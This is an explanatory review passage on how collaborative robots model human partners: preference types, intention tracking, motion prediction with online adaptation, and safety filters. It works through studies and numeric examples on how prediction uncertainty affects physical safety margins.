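A robot can also model each worker individually instead of using types. According to *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), this is difficult because the robot must learn what the person does and what they want at the same time, when both partners act at once and have different actions available. Human teams use a method that helps with this, called cross-training, in which members swap jobs to learn what the others expect.

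*Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) applied cross-training to the same screw-and-drill task. In the forward phase, the person places screws and a virtual robot drills, and the robot updates its estimate of what the person does next. They then swap roles, and each time the person drills at some step of the task, the robot adds a fixed bonus to its reward for drilling at that step. It recalculates its policy before the next round. The robot's estimates start from imaginary observations, so it can assign a nonzero probability to a move it has never seen. Given enough rounds, such a robot could learn to work with the PPDPDD worker, but it would need a training session with every new person.

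The experiment compared cross-training with a standard method in which the person rates each robot action as good, neutral or bad. Thirty-six people took part, and the robot always started with a policy that contradicted the person's stated preference. After training, the robot's policy matched 96% of the drilling actions that participants wanted in the cross-training group and 75% in the rating group.

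With the real robot, Nikolaidis and Shah analysed the 20 people who preferred to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one. In the cross-trained group, person and robot moved at the same time for 5.44 seconds, compared with 3.18 seconds in the other group, an increase of 71%. People in the cross-trained group waited for the robot for 7.19 seconds, compared with 10.17 seconds in the other group, a reduction of 29%. The paper reports this reduction as 41%, which is the difference divided by the smaller number.

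The sequence recorded for these 20 people also depends on whether the log uses the start or end time of each action. Start times give PDPDPD. If placing is quicker than drilling, end times give PPDPDD for the same work, which neither type in the worked example can represent.

Cross-trained participants also trusted the robot more (3.84 out of 5 against 2.82), while some in the other group stood back when the arm moved. Nikolaidis and Shah suggest that cross-training may reduce fear and tension. But with more trust and more simultaneous movement, a person's hand spends longer near a moving drill. That is fine for physical safety as long as the robot has learned the right preference, but if it hasn't, the person is closer when it makes a mistake.

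Eight of the 36 participants changed their preference during training. The type-based method assumes that a person's type stays the same within a demonstration. The 2014 team also assumed that it would carry over to the real task, which participants confirmed in a questionnaire. A stable type is a much safer assumption for one laboratory session than for months on a production line, where people get tired and learn shortcuts. The planning model can represent a changing type, but someone has to specify the probability of a change. The 2015 study proposes, as future work, a robot that starts from a type and then refines the model for the individual.

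### Partners who change their minds, push or step in

Recent work relaxes the assumption that a person's type stays constant. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, built a kitchen robot for people who switch recipes halfway. The robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions and checks whether any known way of making a dish could have produced them. If none could, it infers a switch. It then looks for earlier actions that still fit a single recipe, giving priority to those that many recipes share. In a test with a real robot, the cook switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait, and the robot detected the switch when the yogurt went into a glass instead of the blender.

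That cook was one of the researchers. The main evidence comes from simulated people and covers all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. When the simulated person changed goals, the robot settled on the right recipe sooner than the comparison methods did, even if the person made a mistake in one step out of ten. The robot still needs a complete list of goals, and it has only one explanation for behaviour that fits none of them. A robot that reasoned this way at the screw bench would probably mistake the PPDPDD worker for someone who keeps changing their mind.

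Assembly robots face a similar problem. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), a person lines up four pairs of wire connectors in whatever order they like, and the robot has to infer which pair to press together next. In *Learning to Assist* (2026), vision-language-action policies must recognise whether a person is building the seat or the back of a small chair before handing over the right bolts and tool.

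A person carrying something with a partner also shows what they want by pushing and pulling. In *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026) trained a neural network on recordings of 31 pairs of people carrying a 27 kg stretcher-like object, without sorting people into types. The network uses the object's recent motion and the planned route to predict how a human pair would move it next. The robot takes the first step of that prediction as its target, then adjusts the target to the forces it measures at its gripper, so the person can always push it off the predicted course.

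Six members of the research group each carried a box with the robot 18 times. The network reduced interaction work, a measure of physical effort between the partners, by 59.2% compared with a robot that only gave way to pushes, and by 20.4% compared with a hand-designed planner. The network is better than a fixed list of types in one respect, because a wrong prediction makes the person work somewhat harder but doesn't commit the robot to the wrong type. However, the person must be able to push back. That is easy with a 3.75 kg box, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with a heavy load.

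Force can be an ambiguous sign of what a partner intends. The robot in *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) follows a light push at its hand and keeps moving in that direction by itself, but it braces against a steady push on its torso to stay upright. A worker trapped against a wall by the robot might well push on its torso, and the robot could resist. Partners also differ in how readily they give way. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) models this with a "stubbornness" value that changes over time, so the person and robot can each adapt when they disagree about which gap to carry the object through.

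When a person stops a robot and corrects it, both the timing of the intervention and what they do instead are evidence of their preferences. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses both, drawing on 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm. The method assumes that the person thought the arm's behaviour was getting worse until they intervened, and that they preferred the corrected path to the one it replaced, even if it wasn't the best possible path. What people did instead was especially useful for inferring the goal, while the run-up to the intervention was better for predicting when the next one would come. A model that combined the two did about as well on people whose corrections it had never seen. So far it has only made predictions from recordings and hasn't controlled a robot.

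### The "safe" type and physical safety

The "safe" type describes people who want all the screws in place before drilling starts. That order probably keeps hands away from the drill most of the time, but the name can mislead because the reward function contains no limit on distance, speed or force. If the robot mistakes such a person for the "efficient" type, it starts drilling while they are still placing screws.

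A robot can endanger a worker even when it has identified the worker's type correctly. In the worked example, the PPPDDD type gives probability zero to placing a screw once drilling has begun, but a worker of that type may still reach back to fix a crooked third screw. If the robot used this probability to decide whether the bench was clear, it would rule out a hand there just as the worker reached back. The drill therefore needs a separate safeguard, such as the protective distance or a force limit, that works regardless of which type the robot has inferred.

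In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) argue that each newly learned task needs its own safety assessment, and so does the learning process. They point out that a safe demonstration isn't enough, because a robot whose hand and grip differ from the teacher's may reach the same result through a different motion. A robot that learns by trial and error also has to try some undesirable actions to learn that they are undesirable, possibly with its teacher standing next to it.

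Studies of preference learning seldom measure such hazards. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learned from the feedback of real people. Ten were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Four measured robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions, and only one measured how safe people said they felt. In the paper's own virtual-reality experiment with a moving robot, voluntary feedback reflected people's sense of safety more closely than feedback the system asked for.

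## How does a robot learn to predict a person's next move?

Even if a robot knows that a worker prefers to place all the screws first, it needs a model of movement to predict where the worker's hand will be half a second from now. The model usually works from the last few tracked positions of the person's body. Engineers either fit the model directly to the movement or assume that the person is pursuing a goal and calculate what someone with that goal would do.

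### Fitting the movement or inferring the goal

A direct predictor is a formula that turns the recent positions of a person's hand into future ones. The simplest version assumes the hand will keep its current speed and direction, so it needs no training. A linear model multiplies each recent position by a learned weight and adds up the results. A neural network passes the positions through several layers of such sums, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, so it can also represent a hand that slows down before grasping something.

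A goal-based predictor contains a reward function, which at the gearbox bench would score possible reaches for effort and distance from the arm. The predictor would use the first few centimetres of movement to infer which bin the worker wants, then predict the rest of the reach. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) call the direct kind of model a black box and the goal-based kind a grey box, because the second makes assumptions about how the person decides.

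Direct and goal-based predictors fail in different situations. After someone moves the bins, a direct predictor will keep predicting reaches to their old places, while a goal-based one can adjust. If the worker lunges for a falling screw, the goal-based predictor can only classify the lunge as an odd reach for one of the bins, but a direct predictor may still predict the next tenth of a second of movement fairly well.

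### Correcting the model while the person works

Either kind of model starts out describing people in general, but a particular worker may be faster or slower than average. *Online adaptation* means updating the human model from what the person does during the interaction. Pandya and Liu do this with a linear model that calculates the person's next position and velocity from the current ones and from features that depend on the person's goal and the robot's position. The robot receives the goal as an input, so the method draws on both approaches.

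At every time step, the robot goes through the same loop:

1. It predicts the person's next state with its current weights.
2. It observes the actual state and subtracts the prediction to get the error.
3. It corrects the weights.
4. It updates the *covariance*, which states how uncertain the next prediction is.

The correction uses a method called recursive least squares. With a single weight, the rule is:

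new weight = old weight + gain × input × error

The gain sets how strongly the robot reacts to an error, and the robot recalculates it before each correction:

new gain = old gain ÷ (λ + input² × old gain)

The number λ, the forgetting factor, is 1 or slightly less.

Suppose the weight is the share of the remaining distance to the bin that the hand covers in one time step. The robot assumes 0.10, but this worker's true value is 0.20. The hand is 0.5 m from the bin, so the robot predicts a move of 0.05 m and observes one of 0.10 m. With a starting gain of 4 and λ = 1, the new gain is 4 ÷ (1 + 0.25 × 4) = 2. The weight therefore rises by 2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05, to 0.15. The next two steps follow in the same way:

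| Distance to bin | Predicted move | Actual move | Error | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm | 50 mm | 0.150 |
| 400 mm | 60 mm | 80 mm | 20 mm | 0.162 |
| 320 mm | 52 mm | 64 mm | 12 mm | 0.167 |

The corrections shrink partly because the errors do and partly because the gain falls as observations accumulate. With λ = 1, the robot gets the same weight as if it had refitted to its starting guess and everything it had seen so far, without storing the old data. But if a worker gets tired after three hours, the new observations have to outweigh three hours of earlier ones. A λ below 1 solves this by gradually discounting old data. At λ = 0.998 and 20 updates a second, an observation loses half its influence in about 17 seconds.

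With one weight and one direction of movement, the covariance is just a variance, the square of the typical error:

variance of the prediction = input² × variance of the weight + variance of random movement

If the weight is typically off by 0.1 and the hand is 500 mm from the bin, the weight contributes an error of about 50 mm. Random movement of 10 mm raises the total only to 51 mm, because the total is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. At 100 mm from the bin, the weight contributes only 10 mm, and the total is 14 mm. Observing the worker for longer reduces the error from the weight but not the error from random movement. Pandya and Liu's safety filter sets its margin from the total error.

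The covariance depends on two numbers that the robot doesn't learn: the size of the random movement and the average rate at which the person's weights drift. The errors the robot measures in step 2 don't enter the covariance equations. If a worker starts doing something new and the predictions miss badly, the robot adjusts the weights, but the misses don't directly increase its stated uncertainty. In Pandya and Liu's simulations, the prediction error jumped whenever the simulated person switched to another goal.

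### Why robots often adapt only the last layer

A neural network may have thousands of weights, and one new observation provides little information about most of them. But its last layer is just a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute, so the robot can run the same recursive loop on that layer, with those features as the inputs. The earlier layers keep the weights learned from many people before the interaction began.

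The robot can give existing features more or less weight but can't create new ones. So if the training data contained only right-handed reaches, the network may have no feature that distinguishes left-handed reaches from right-handed ones.

Adaptation can also worsen the network's predictions for situations outside the current interaction. Pandya and Liu trained a four-layer network on simulated people who avoided the robot more strongly than the person it then had to predict. As the last layer adapted, predictions for other situations became slightly worse. They explain that adaptation is designed to overfit to recent movements, so the network may "forget" its earlier training. Their linear model didn't have this problem, because improving it for the current situation also improved it elsewhere.

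### A test of prediction with a real arm

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction*, tested whether any of this helps when a person works close to a real industrial arm. The arm fetched computer parts while a camera followed the person's right wrist. The person made four kinds of reaching movement and had instructions not to react to the robot unless safety was at risk, so the arm had to avoid the person.

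The team compared a linear model and a small neural network, each with and without online adaptation. All four predicted the next three wrist positions from the last three, or roughly 0.15 seconds ahead at about 20 updates a second. Each predictor learned from 30 recordings of each movement and then ran in 80 trials, and another 80 trials used no prediction. "Distance" in the table is the gap between the closest points of person and robot, averaged over time. Efficiency compares how near the robot stayed to its target with how near it stayed when nobody was there, so a score of 1 would mean the person's presence made no difference.

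| Predictor | Prediction error | Distance | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.26 m | 0.66 |
| Linear, fixed | 0.47 m | 0.92 m | 0.35 |
| Network, fixed | 0.23 m | 0.55 m | 0.40 |
| Linear, adaptive | 0.14 m | 0.56 m | 0.57 |
| Network, adaptive | 0.12 m | 0.56 m | 0.55 |

Adaptation improved accuracy, and it mattered more than the type of model, since the adaptive linear model was more accurate than the fixed network. It also made the robot more efficient. With a poor predictor, the arm avoided places the person wasn't going to, while the adaptive models let it return to its task sooner.

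The result for safety is harder to interpret. Every predictor at least doubled the average distance. Without prediction, that average was below the 0.3 m that Zhao and colleagues treat as the safe minimum. But the worst predictor, which was wrong by almost half a metre, produced the largest average distance. A robot can score well on this measure by keeping away for any reason, including a wrong prediction. The measure is also an average, so an arm could score 0.56 m and still have come within a few centimetres of the wrist once.

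Prediction also lowered efficiency. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adaptive prediction restored it to the level without prediction, but in their figures it was still 13 to 17% lower. The software was also told in advance which of the four movements the person would make, which a robot at a real bench would have to infer.

### Goal-based and direct models in a driving task

Swamy and colleagues used a driving simulation to compare goal-based prediction, direct prediction, and *model-free* learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error what earns a high score, without predicting what the person will do. A robot car drives in the middle of three lanes. Trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and another car is coming up from behind. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of the other car, but that car's driver has to make room.

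The driver was also a program. It weighed progress, lane-keeping, smooth control and distance from other cars, and it received the robot's plan in advance. The goal-based model contained exactly these considerations and only had to learn their relative importance, which is the most favourable case possible for that model.

Both predictors first learned from recordings of the driver alone on the road, which didn't show how the driver reacts to other cars. The goal-based model still predicted that the driver would brake for a car pulling in, because it assumes that drivers avoid collisions, so the robot using it could merge in front. The direct model, a neural network, predicted that the driver would carry on regardless, so the robot using it waited and merged behind.

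More data didn't solve the problem. The team recorded the driver near a car moving at constant speed, but the driver reacted only mildly. They also let the robot gather its own data and retrain, but because it always waited, it never saw the driver make room and so kept waiting. The network matched the goal-based model only when the team trained it on data from a robot that was already driving optimally, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. Model-free learning used several orders of magnitude more data and still did far worse.

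Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways that broke the goal-based model's assumptions. For example, one version had blind spots and another planned only one step ahead. At first, the goal-based robot performed better with all eight versions. With enough suitable data, the network matched it in most cases but didn't surpass it. Goal-based models trained on the original driver also transferred better to the altered ones.

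Part of that success was luck, because a prediction error happened to make up for the robot planning only a short way ahead. One altered driver was aggressive and tried to stay in front of the robot car. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the robot pulled in ahead. This was the wrong choice over the short stretch that the robot planned for, but it earned more reward than waiting did over the whole drive.

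A higher reward doesn't mean a safer robot, however. The researchers chose how much progress and collision avoidance each counted toward the score, and a robot that wrongly expects people to give way is dangerous beside a real person. Swamy and colleagues warn that the same kind of error could produce a worse plan in another task. They also expect direct models to perform best eventually if they have enough data from the right situations.

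### Covariate shift

The network failed partly because of *covariate shift*, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which someone later uses it. This difference usually makes the model less accurate. A robot can cause the shift itself. Suppose engineers train a predictor on recordings of a worker at the bench while the arm stays parked on the right. The predictor is accurate for people working next to a parked arm. When the robot uses it to plan a move to the left, the arm comes towards the worker, who reacts in a way that isn't in the recordings.

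Errors can also compound when a model predicts many steps ahead. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step while the situation is familiar. A mistake leads to a slightly unfamiliar situation, and in the worst case the model then gets every later step wrong too. Over 10 steps, a mistake at the first step makes all 10 wrong, a mistake at the second makes 9 wrong, and so on, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most 1% × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 0.55. Over 20 steps, the maximum is 1% × 210 = 2.1, almost four times as high. If mistakes didn't spread, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2. In general, the maximum over T steps is the error rate × T × (T + 1) ÷ 2, which grows roughly with the square of T.

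This is a worst case, and frequent measurement helps to avoid it. A robot that measures the hand's position 20 times a second can start each prediction from the hand's actual position. But measurement alone doesn't teach the model how people react to the robot's new behaviour. The standard remedy is to let the robot act, record what people do, retrain the model and repeat. Swamy and colleagues point out that this can be unsafe, because someone has to interact with the robot while its model is still poor. The remedy also fails if the robot never tries the action it needs to learn about, as their own robot shows.

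### Large datasets and pretrained models

Another way to reduce covariate shift is to train on so many situations that few remain unfamiliar. The best evidence that this works comes from the driverless-car company Waymo. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models there on 447,000 hours of driving. The models use 5 seconds of history to predict the next 11 seconds for up to eight road users together, including pedestrians and cyclists. As the team used more computing power, the models became steadily better at both predicting accurately and driving a simulated car.

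How well a model drives matters more than how well it predicts recorded traffic, because a model can predict well and still drive badly once its own actions change the traffic. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that more data made the predicted paths steadily more accurate but didn't keep improving the driving in a simulator.

A predictor trained on a large dataset may do badly when the robot's setup differs from the one used for the recordings, for example when its camera has a different frame rate. In *OmniTraj*, Gao, Luan and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on many datasets of human trajectories and gave it the frame rate as an input. This cut the error by over 70% in difficult transfers to setups the model hadn't been trained on.

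Manufacturing lacks large, interaction-rich datasets like Waymo's. *PrediFlow* (2025), which predicts what people will do as they take products apart with a robot, therefore relied on a custom dataset. The robot doesn't yet act on these predictions.

The most accurate recent predictors for people near robots therefore train on much smaller datasets. In *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Lin and Cui (2026) built a network that uses the recent motion of both the person and the robot. It outperformed eight earlier methods on three datasets. The table compares its average error across the tracked joints, one second ahead, with that of a simplified version that doesn't use the robot's motion.

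| Setting | Person and robot | Person only |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks with an arm | 46.7 mm | 47.1 mm |
| Assembly line with an arm | 78.7 mm | 81.0 mm |
| Encounters with a four-legged robot | 100.1 mm | 103.7 mm |

Adding the robot's motion as an input reduced the error by only 1 to 3%, and several of the older methods became less accurate with it. This doesn't show that people ignore robots, because a person's own recent movement may already reflect most of their reaction, or the recordings may include too few strong reactions to learn from, as in the driving task.

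Predictions can also be much less accurate in the most dangerous moments than the averages suggest. The error after one second was 40 mm when a person circled the four-legged robot and avoided it, but 183 and 209 mm in two kinds of collision. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger errors to abrupt changes of movement, which are hard for a model that gives a single prediction.

A robot can allow for large prediction errors if it can estimate when they are likely. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a covariance along with each joint's position. They used the covariance to draw a sphere around each predicted joint that should have contained the true position 99.99% of the time. The covariances were too small, so the spheres missed 0.68% of positions, 68 times the intended rate. The team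 then rescaled the spheres with conformal prediction, which sets error margins using past prediction errors, and the misses fell to 0.016%. The corrected regions still had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than regions that allow for movement at 2 m/s in any direction.

Vision-language-action policies usually make no separate prediction of the person. What they learn about people is implicit in the motor commands they output. *Learning to Assist* trained two such robots on 100 demonstrations of each task. One used a large model pretrained on general robot manipulation, and the other used a network trained only on the task at hand. In ten runs of assembling a small chair with a person, the pretrained model always finished and averaged 0.1 mistakes per run. The other finished half its runs, averaged 6.2 mistakes per run, and succeeded only when the person assembled the parts in one of the two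 possible orders. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

Even the better model misjudged the person's timing. Policies of this kind output a short sequence of commands at once, here covering 1.6 seconds. Some of the demonstrated sequences began while the person was still working and ended with the robot moving to hand something over. The model therefore learned to start some handovers too early, and it sometimes held out a tool before the person had put out a hand. The team reduced these false starts by steering the command sequences while the robot worked. In a study with 16 people, this let the robot execute longer sequences, work faster and fail less often than a cautious version that replanned more frequently.

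A policy that makes no explicit prediction has no covariance to pass to a safety filter. *Robotic Assistant* (2025) trains its policy to also output the position and orientation of the partner's hand, so engineers could at least compare that output with where the hand actually is.

### How accurate does the model need to be?

Researchers usually rank predictors by their average distance from the true path, but using a higher-ranked predictor may not make a robot better. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni et al., 2026) tested this with 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of participants built block towers in a 3.5 m by 3.5 m area while a robot drove among them at up to 0.3 m/s. The robot either ignored the participants or used one of four predictors, and everyone experienced all five versions.

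Predictions that assumed people keep walking at the same velocity were off by an average of 1.15 m in Michigan and 0.93 m in Toulouse over a 4.8-second horizon. A neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians did slightly worse, at 1.20 and 1.09 m. Teams were less productive when prediction error was lower, and the error had no clear effect on the discomfort or workload people reported. The robot that ignored people reached its destinations fastest, but people found it less comfortable than the robot with the network. At 0.3 m/s it was probably easy to walk around, so the result is weak evidence about a fast robot arm.

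Stratton and colleagues explain that predictions with the same average error can differ greatly in speed and direction. If the robot underestimates how fast someone is walking, it may try to cross in front of them and block their way. If it overestimates their speed by the same amount, it might only have to wait. One of the predictors relied on the assumption that people would help avoid collisions, but in Michigan, people on average did nothing to avoid the robot and even moved slightly towards a collision.

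These results support Markkula and Dogar's argument that a model should be most accurate about the aspects of human behaviour that most affect the outcome. For a robot taking over a role that people already perform, Markkula and Dogar suggest identifying these aspects by asking how far each could be simplified before the interaction turned out differently.

A model of a driver following another car can be simplified quite far. Keeping speeds and braking within the normal human range may be enough for the robot to drive in a human-like way. Predicting the car in front for safety takes more, because real drivers sometimes react late and brake hard. A model that leaves out those extremes will make the robot follow too closely, even if its average error is small. The model may still only need to include these rare cases in its range of possibilities, without explaining where the driver was looking.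 Merging is more demanding, since the model probably also has to cover how drivers signal their intentions and respond to those of others. Markkula and Dogar present these requirements as hypotheses that experiments still need to test.

At the gearbox bench, a 10 cm error in the predicted path to the left bin may not matter while the arm is working on the right. But if the robot predicts the wrong bin, or the correct one half a second too late, it can move the arm into the path of the worker's hand.

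## How does a safety guarantee use the human model, and when does it fail?

A prediction protects people only when the robot uses it to change a movement. When the robot's planner proposes a command that could lead to an unsafe state, Pandya and Liu's safety filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies a mathematical rule.

### Building the filter

The designer first chooses a *safe set*, which contains every situation that counts as acceptable. Here these are the situations in which the distance d between person and robot is at least d_min. Checking only the distance would be too late, because a command to the motors changes the arm's acceleration, and an arm that is moving fast at 51 cm will pass 50 cm before it can stop. Pandya and Liu therefore combine the distance and its rate of change in one number, the safety index φ:

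φ = d_min² + ρ − d² − k × (rate of change of d)

The designer sets the positive constants ρ and k. The gap's rate of change is negative while the gap is closing, so φ is higher when the robot and person are approaching each other fast, as well as when they are close together. Whenever φ is zero or more, the robot has to make φ fall at a rate of at least η, another small constant.

Suppose d_min is 0.5 m, ρ is 0.1, k is 1 and the arm is 1 m from the worker. Then φ is 0.25 + 0.1 − 1 plus the closing speed, or the closing speed minus 0.65. At a closing speed of 0.3 m/s, φ is −0.35 and the filter leaves the command alone. At 0.8 m/s, φ is 0.15 and the filter has to act. The rule works like a speed limit that tightens as the gap shrinks:

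| Distance | Closing speed at which the filter starts to act |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.65 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.29 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.01 m/s |

This keeps the gap from shrinking below 0.5 m as long as φ never rises above zero. When the gap is exactly 0.5 m, d² and d_min² cancel out, so φ can be zero or less only if the gap is growing by at least 0.1 m/s. φ never rises above zero if it starts below zero and the robot obeys the rule, because φ then has to fall as soon as it reaches zero.

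The rule also determines how hard the robot must brake. At 1 m and 0.8 m/s, φ rises by 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6 per second without braking, and each 1 m/s² of braking lowers that rate by 1. With η at 0.1, the arm must brake at 1.7 m/s² or more. The filter therefore replaces a command to speed up with braking at exactly 1.7 m/s², but leaves a command to brake at 2 m/s² unchanged. For a robot that can move in any direction, the rule restricts only the part of the command along the line to the person, so the filter doesn't change sideways movement.

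When Pandya and Liu's simulated robot simply headed for its goal, the filter intervened on average four to seven times in 100 time steps.

### Where the prediction enters

The figure of 1.7 m/s² assumes that the worker is standing still and will stay still. To calculate how φ will change, the robot also needs a prediction of the worker's motion during the next time step. The controller takes the position and velocity that the human model predicts for the end of the step, subtracts the current ones and divides by the length of the step. If the model predicts that the worker will accelerate towards the arm at 0.5 m/s², the arm has to brake about 0.5 m/s² harder.

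The robot also updates the model's covariance along with its weights during recursive least squares. The controller uses this covariance to calculate the standard deviation of φ's rate of change, then requires the rule to hold even if the prediction is wrong by three standard deviations in the dangerous direction. Suppose a time step lasts 0.05 s and the worker's predicted speed at the end of it has a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. Dividing by 0.05 s gives a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s² in the worker's acceleration, so the margin adds 1.2 m/s² of braking. The table leaves out uncertainty about the worker's position.

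| What the model predicts | Standard deviation of predicted speed | Braking required |
|---|---|---|
| Worker stands still | 0 | 1.7 m/s² |
| Worker starts towards the arm | 0 | 2.2 m/s² |
| Worker starts towards the arm | 0.02 m/s | 3.4 m/s² |
| Worker starts towards the arm | 0.04 m/s | 4.6 m/s² |

The guarantee holds only if some available command satisfies the rule, so it would fail in the last row for an arm that can brake at no more than 4 m/s². Pandya and Liu partly allow for this by increasing ρ with the uncertainty, which makes the filter act from farther away.

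Unlike a protective distance, this filter leaves room only for movements that are reasonably likely under the human model, so an overconfident model makes the margin too small.

### What the 99.7% depends on

The controller assumes that prediction errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), in which 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. An error is dangerous only when the person comes closer than predicted. The chance of exceeding the three-standard-deviation margin in that direction is about 0.13%, so the stated 99.7% is slightly cautious if the model is right.

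If the person is more erratic than the model assumes, the same margin covers fewer of the true standard deviations:

| True spread compared with the model's | True standard deviations covered | Chance of exceeding the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 0.13% |
| 1.5 times | 2 | 2.3% |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 3 times | 1 | 16% |

Doubling the spread makes a dangerous error about 50 times as likely. A biased prediction has a similar effect. If the spread is right but the person comes two standard deviations closer than predicted on average, the chance of a dangerous error is 16%.

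The 99.7% probability applies to one time step. Pandya and Liu recompute the safe commands at each step and require each command to satisfy the rule with that probability. This per-step condition doesn't imply a 99.7% chance of staying safe throughout the interaction, although their statement that the controller keeps the system in the safe set with at least 99.7% probability can be read that way. If each of 100 independent steps has a 0.3% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 26%. At 20 steps a second, 100 steps take five seconds. With the doubled spread, the chance of failure at each step is 6.7%, and at least one failure in 100 steps is almost certain.

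A single failure means that φ didn't fall as fast as it should have for a twentieth of a second, and the filter can usually correct that at the next step, so these are not collision probabilities. The filter also does nothing while φ is negative, which is most of the time. But real errors aren't independent. A worker who lunges for a falling housing will keep moving faster than predicted for many steps in a row, and a run of failures is much more dangerous than the same number scattered over a shift.

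A designer could widen the margin from three standard deviations to four, which would reduce the chance of a failure in 100 steps to about 0.3%. That figure assumes the bell curve is accurate for very rare errors, about which there is the least data. If the designer knows only the mean and the spread, and not the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality gives the best available limit. It allows an error beyond three standard deviations in one direction up to 10% of the time, and beyond four up to 5.9%.

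Besides an accurate covariance, the guarantee depends on the robot measuring the person's position without error and knowing the person's goal, as Pandya and Liu's robot does in simulation. Such conditions are common. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, note that many methods with provable guarantees assume perfect models of the robot and its environment, which don't exist in practice.

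### Margins that grow with uncertainty

Another common way to build a filter is with a *control barrier function*. Like φ, it is a number that has to stay at or below zero. Its rule applies all the time, however, and limits how fast the number may rise, with a stricter limit the closer it is to zero. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, made the required distance depend on how certain the robot is about the person's hand:

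h = d_min + uncertainty margin − predicted distance

A neural network predicts the position of the palm over the next second and gives a variance for each predicted point. The software takes the variance along the line between robot and hand, multiplies it by a constant and uses the result as the margin. The margin can't exceed d_min, so the required distance at most doubles, however uncertain the forecast is.

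The team tested the filter on a real arm that swept back and forth while a second robot thrust a wooden hand up towards its path at up to 1 m/s. A human operator then copied the thrust during a handover. The table shows the average number of violations per run. A violation is an instance of the arm being more than 1 cm past the safety boundary, which lies some distance from the hand, so a violation isn't a collision.

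| Information the filter uses | Violations, wooden hand | Violations, operator | Time, operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hand position | 43.0 | 94.3 | 5.8 s |
| Predicted positions | 13.3 | 34.3 | 5.7 s |
| Current and predicted positions, with uncertainty | 0.2 | 2.0 | 5.3 s |

When the team set the uncertainty margin to zero but kept the rest of the new filter, violations with the wooden hand rose from 0.2 to 7.0. The extra caution didn't slow the work down.

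The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, though. All the filters used the same limit on how fast h may rise, which allowed the arm to approach at 1.25 m/s with only 1 cm of margin left. A filter that uses only the current hand position acts very late under that limit, and a stricter one might have prevented many of the 43 violations. The human results come from three runs per filter with one operator, who made a prescribed movement.

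The new filter doesn't strictly guarantee the safety distance either, though it strongly favors keeping it. If no command satisfies every constraint, the software can violate one and incur a penalty, so the arm always has a command to execute. The penalty for violating the constraint on predicted positions is slightly smaller when the forecast is uncertain.

Busellato and colleagues also checked the network's uncertainty estimates against recorded movements. For predictions one second ahead, the 90% intervals contained 90.7% of the true positions, but the 99% intervals contained only 97.6%, so misses were 2.4 times as common as intended. The estimates were accurate for ordinary errors but too low for the rare large ones, which matter most for safety. The spheres in Thumm and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness until the team resized them with conformal prediction.

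### Allowing harmless contact

A larger margin doesn't help when the robot has to work right next to the body. A robot that pulls a sleeve over someone's arm can't stay half a metre away, and if it may not risk any contact, it may find no permitted path at all. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, therefore count a movement as safe if the robot either avoids the person or would hit them only gently. They measure how hard a collision could be by its impact potential:

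impact potential = (1 + e) × relative speed ÷ (1 ÷ robot's mass + 1 ÷ person's mass)

The number e ranges from 0, when the colliding bodies don't bounce, to 1, when they bounce perfectly. Suppose the robot counts as a mass of 4 kg and the person's arm as 2 kg, they don't bounce, and the limit is 1 kg·m/s. They may then collide at a relative speed of up to 0.75 m/s. If the person's arm is already moving towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the robot may move towards the arm at no more than 0.25 m/s. So the robot still has to predict the person's velocity, even though it no longer has to avoid touching them.

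The planner, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gets this prediction from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that learns how the hand moves depending on where the hand and robot are. The method's uncertainty grows where it has little data. The planner uses the prediction and its uncertainty to calculate regions that should contain the hand's future positions and velocities. The robot may enter a region of possible hand positions only if the impact would be harmless at every velocity in the corresponding velocity region. Every plan ends with the robot at rest, so if the planner can't find a new plan, the robot can finish the old one and stop.

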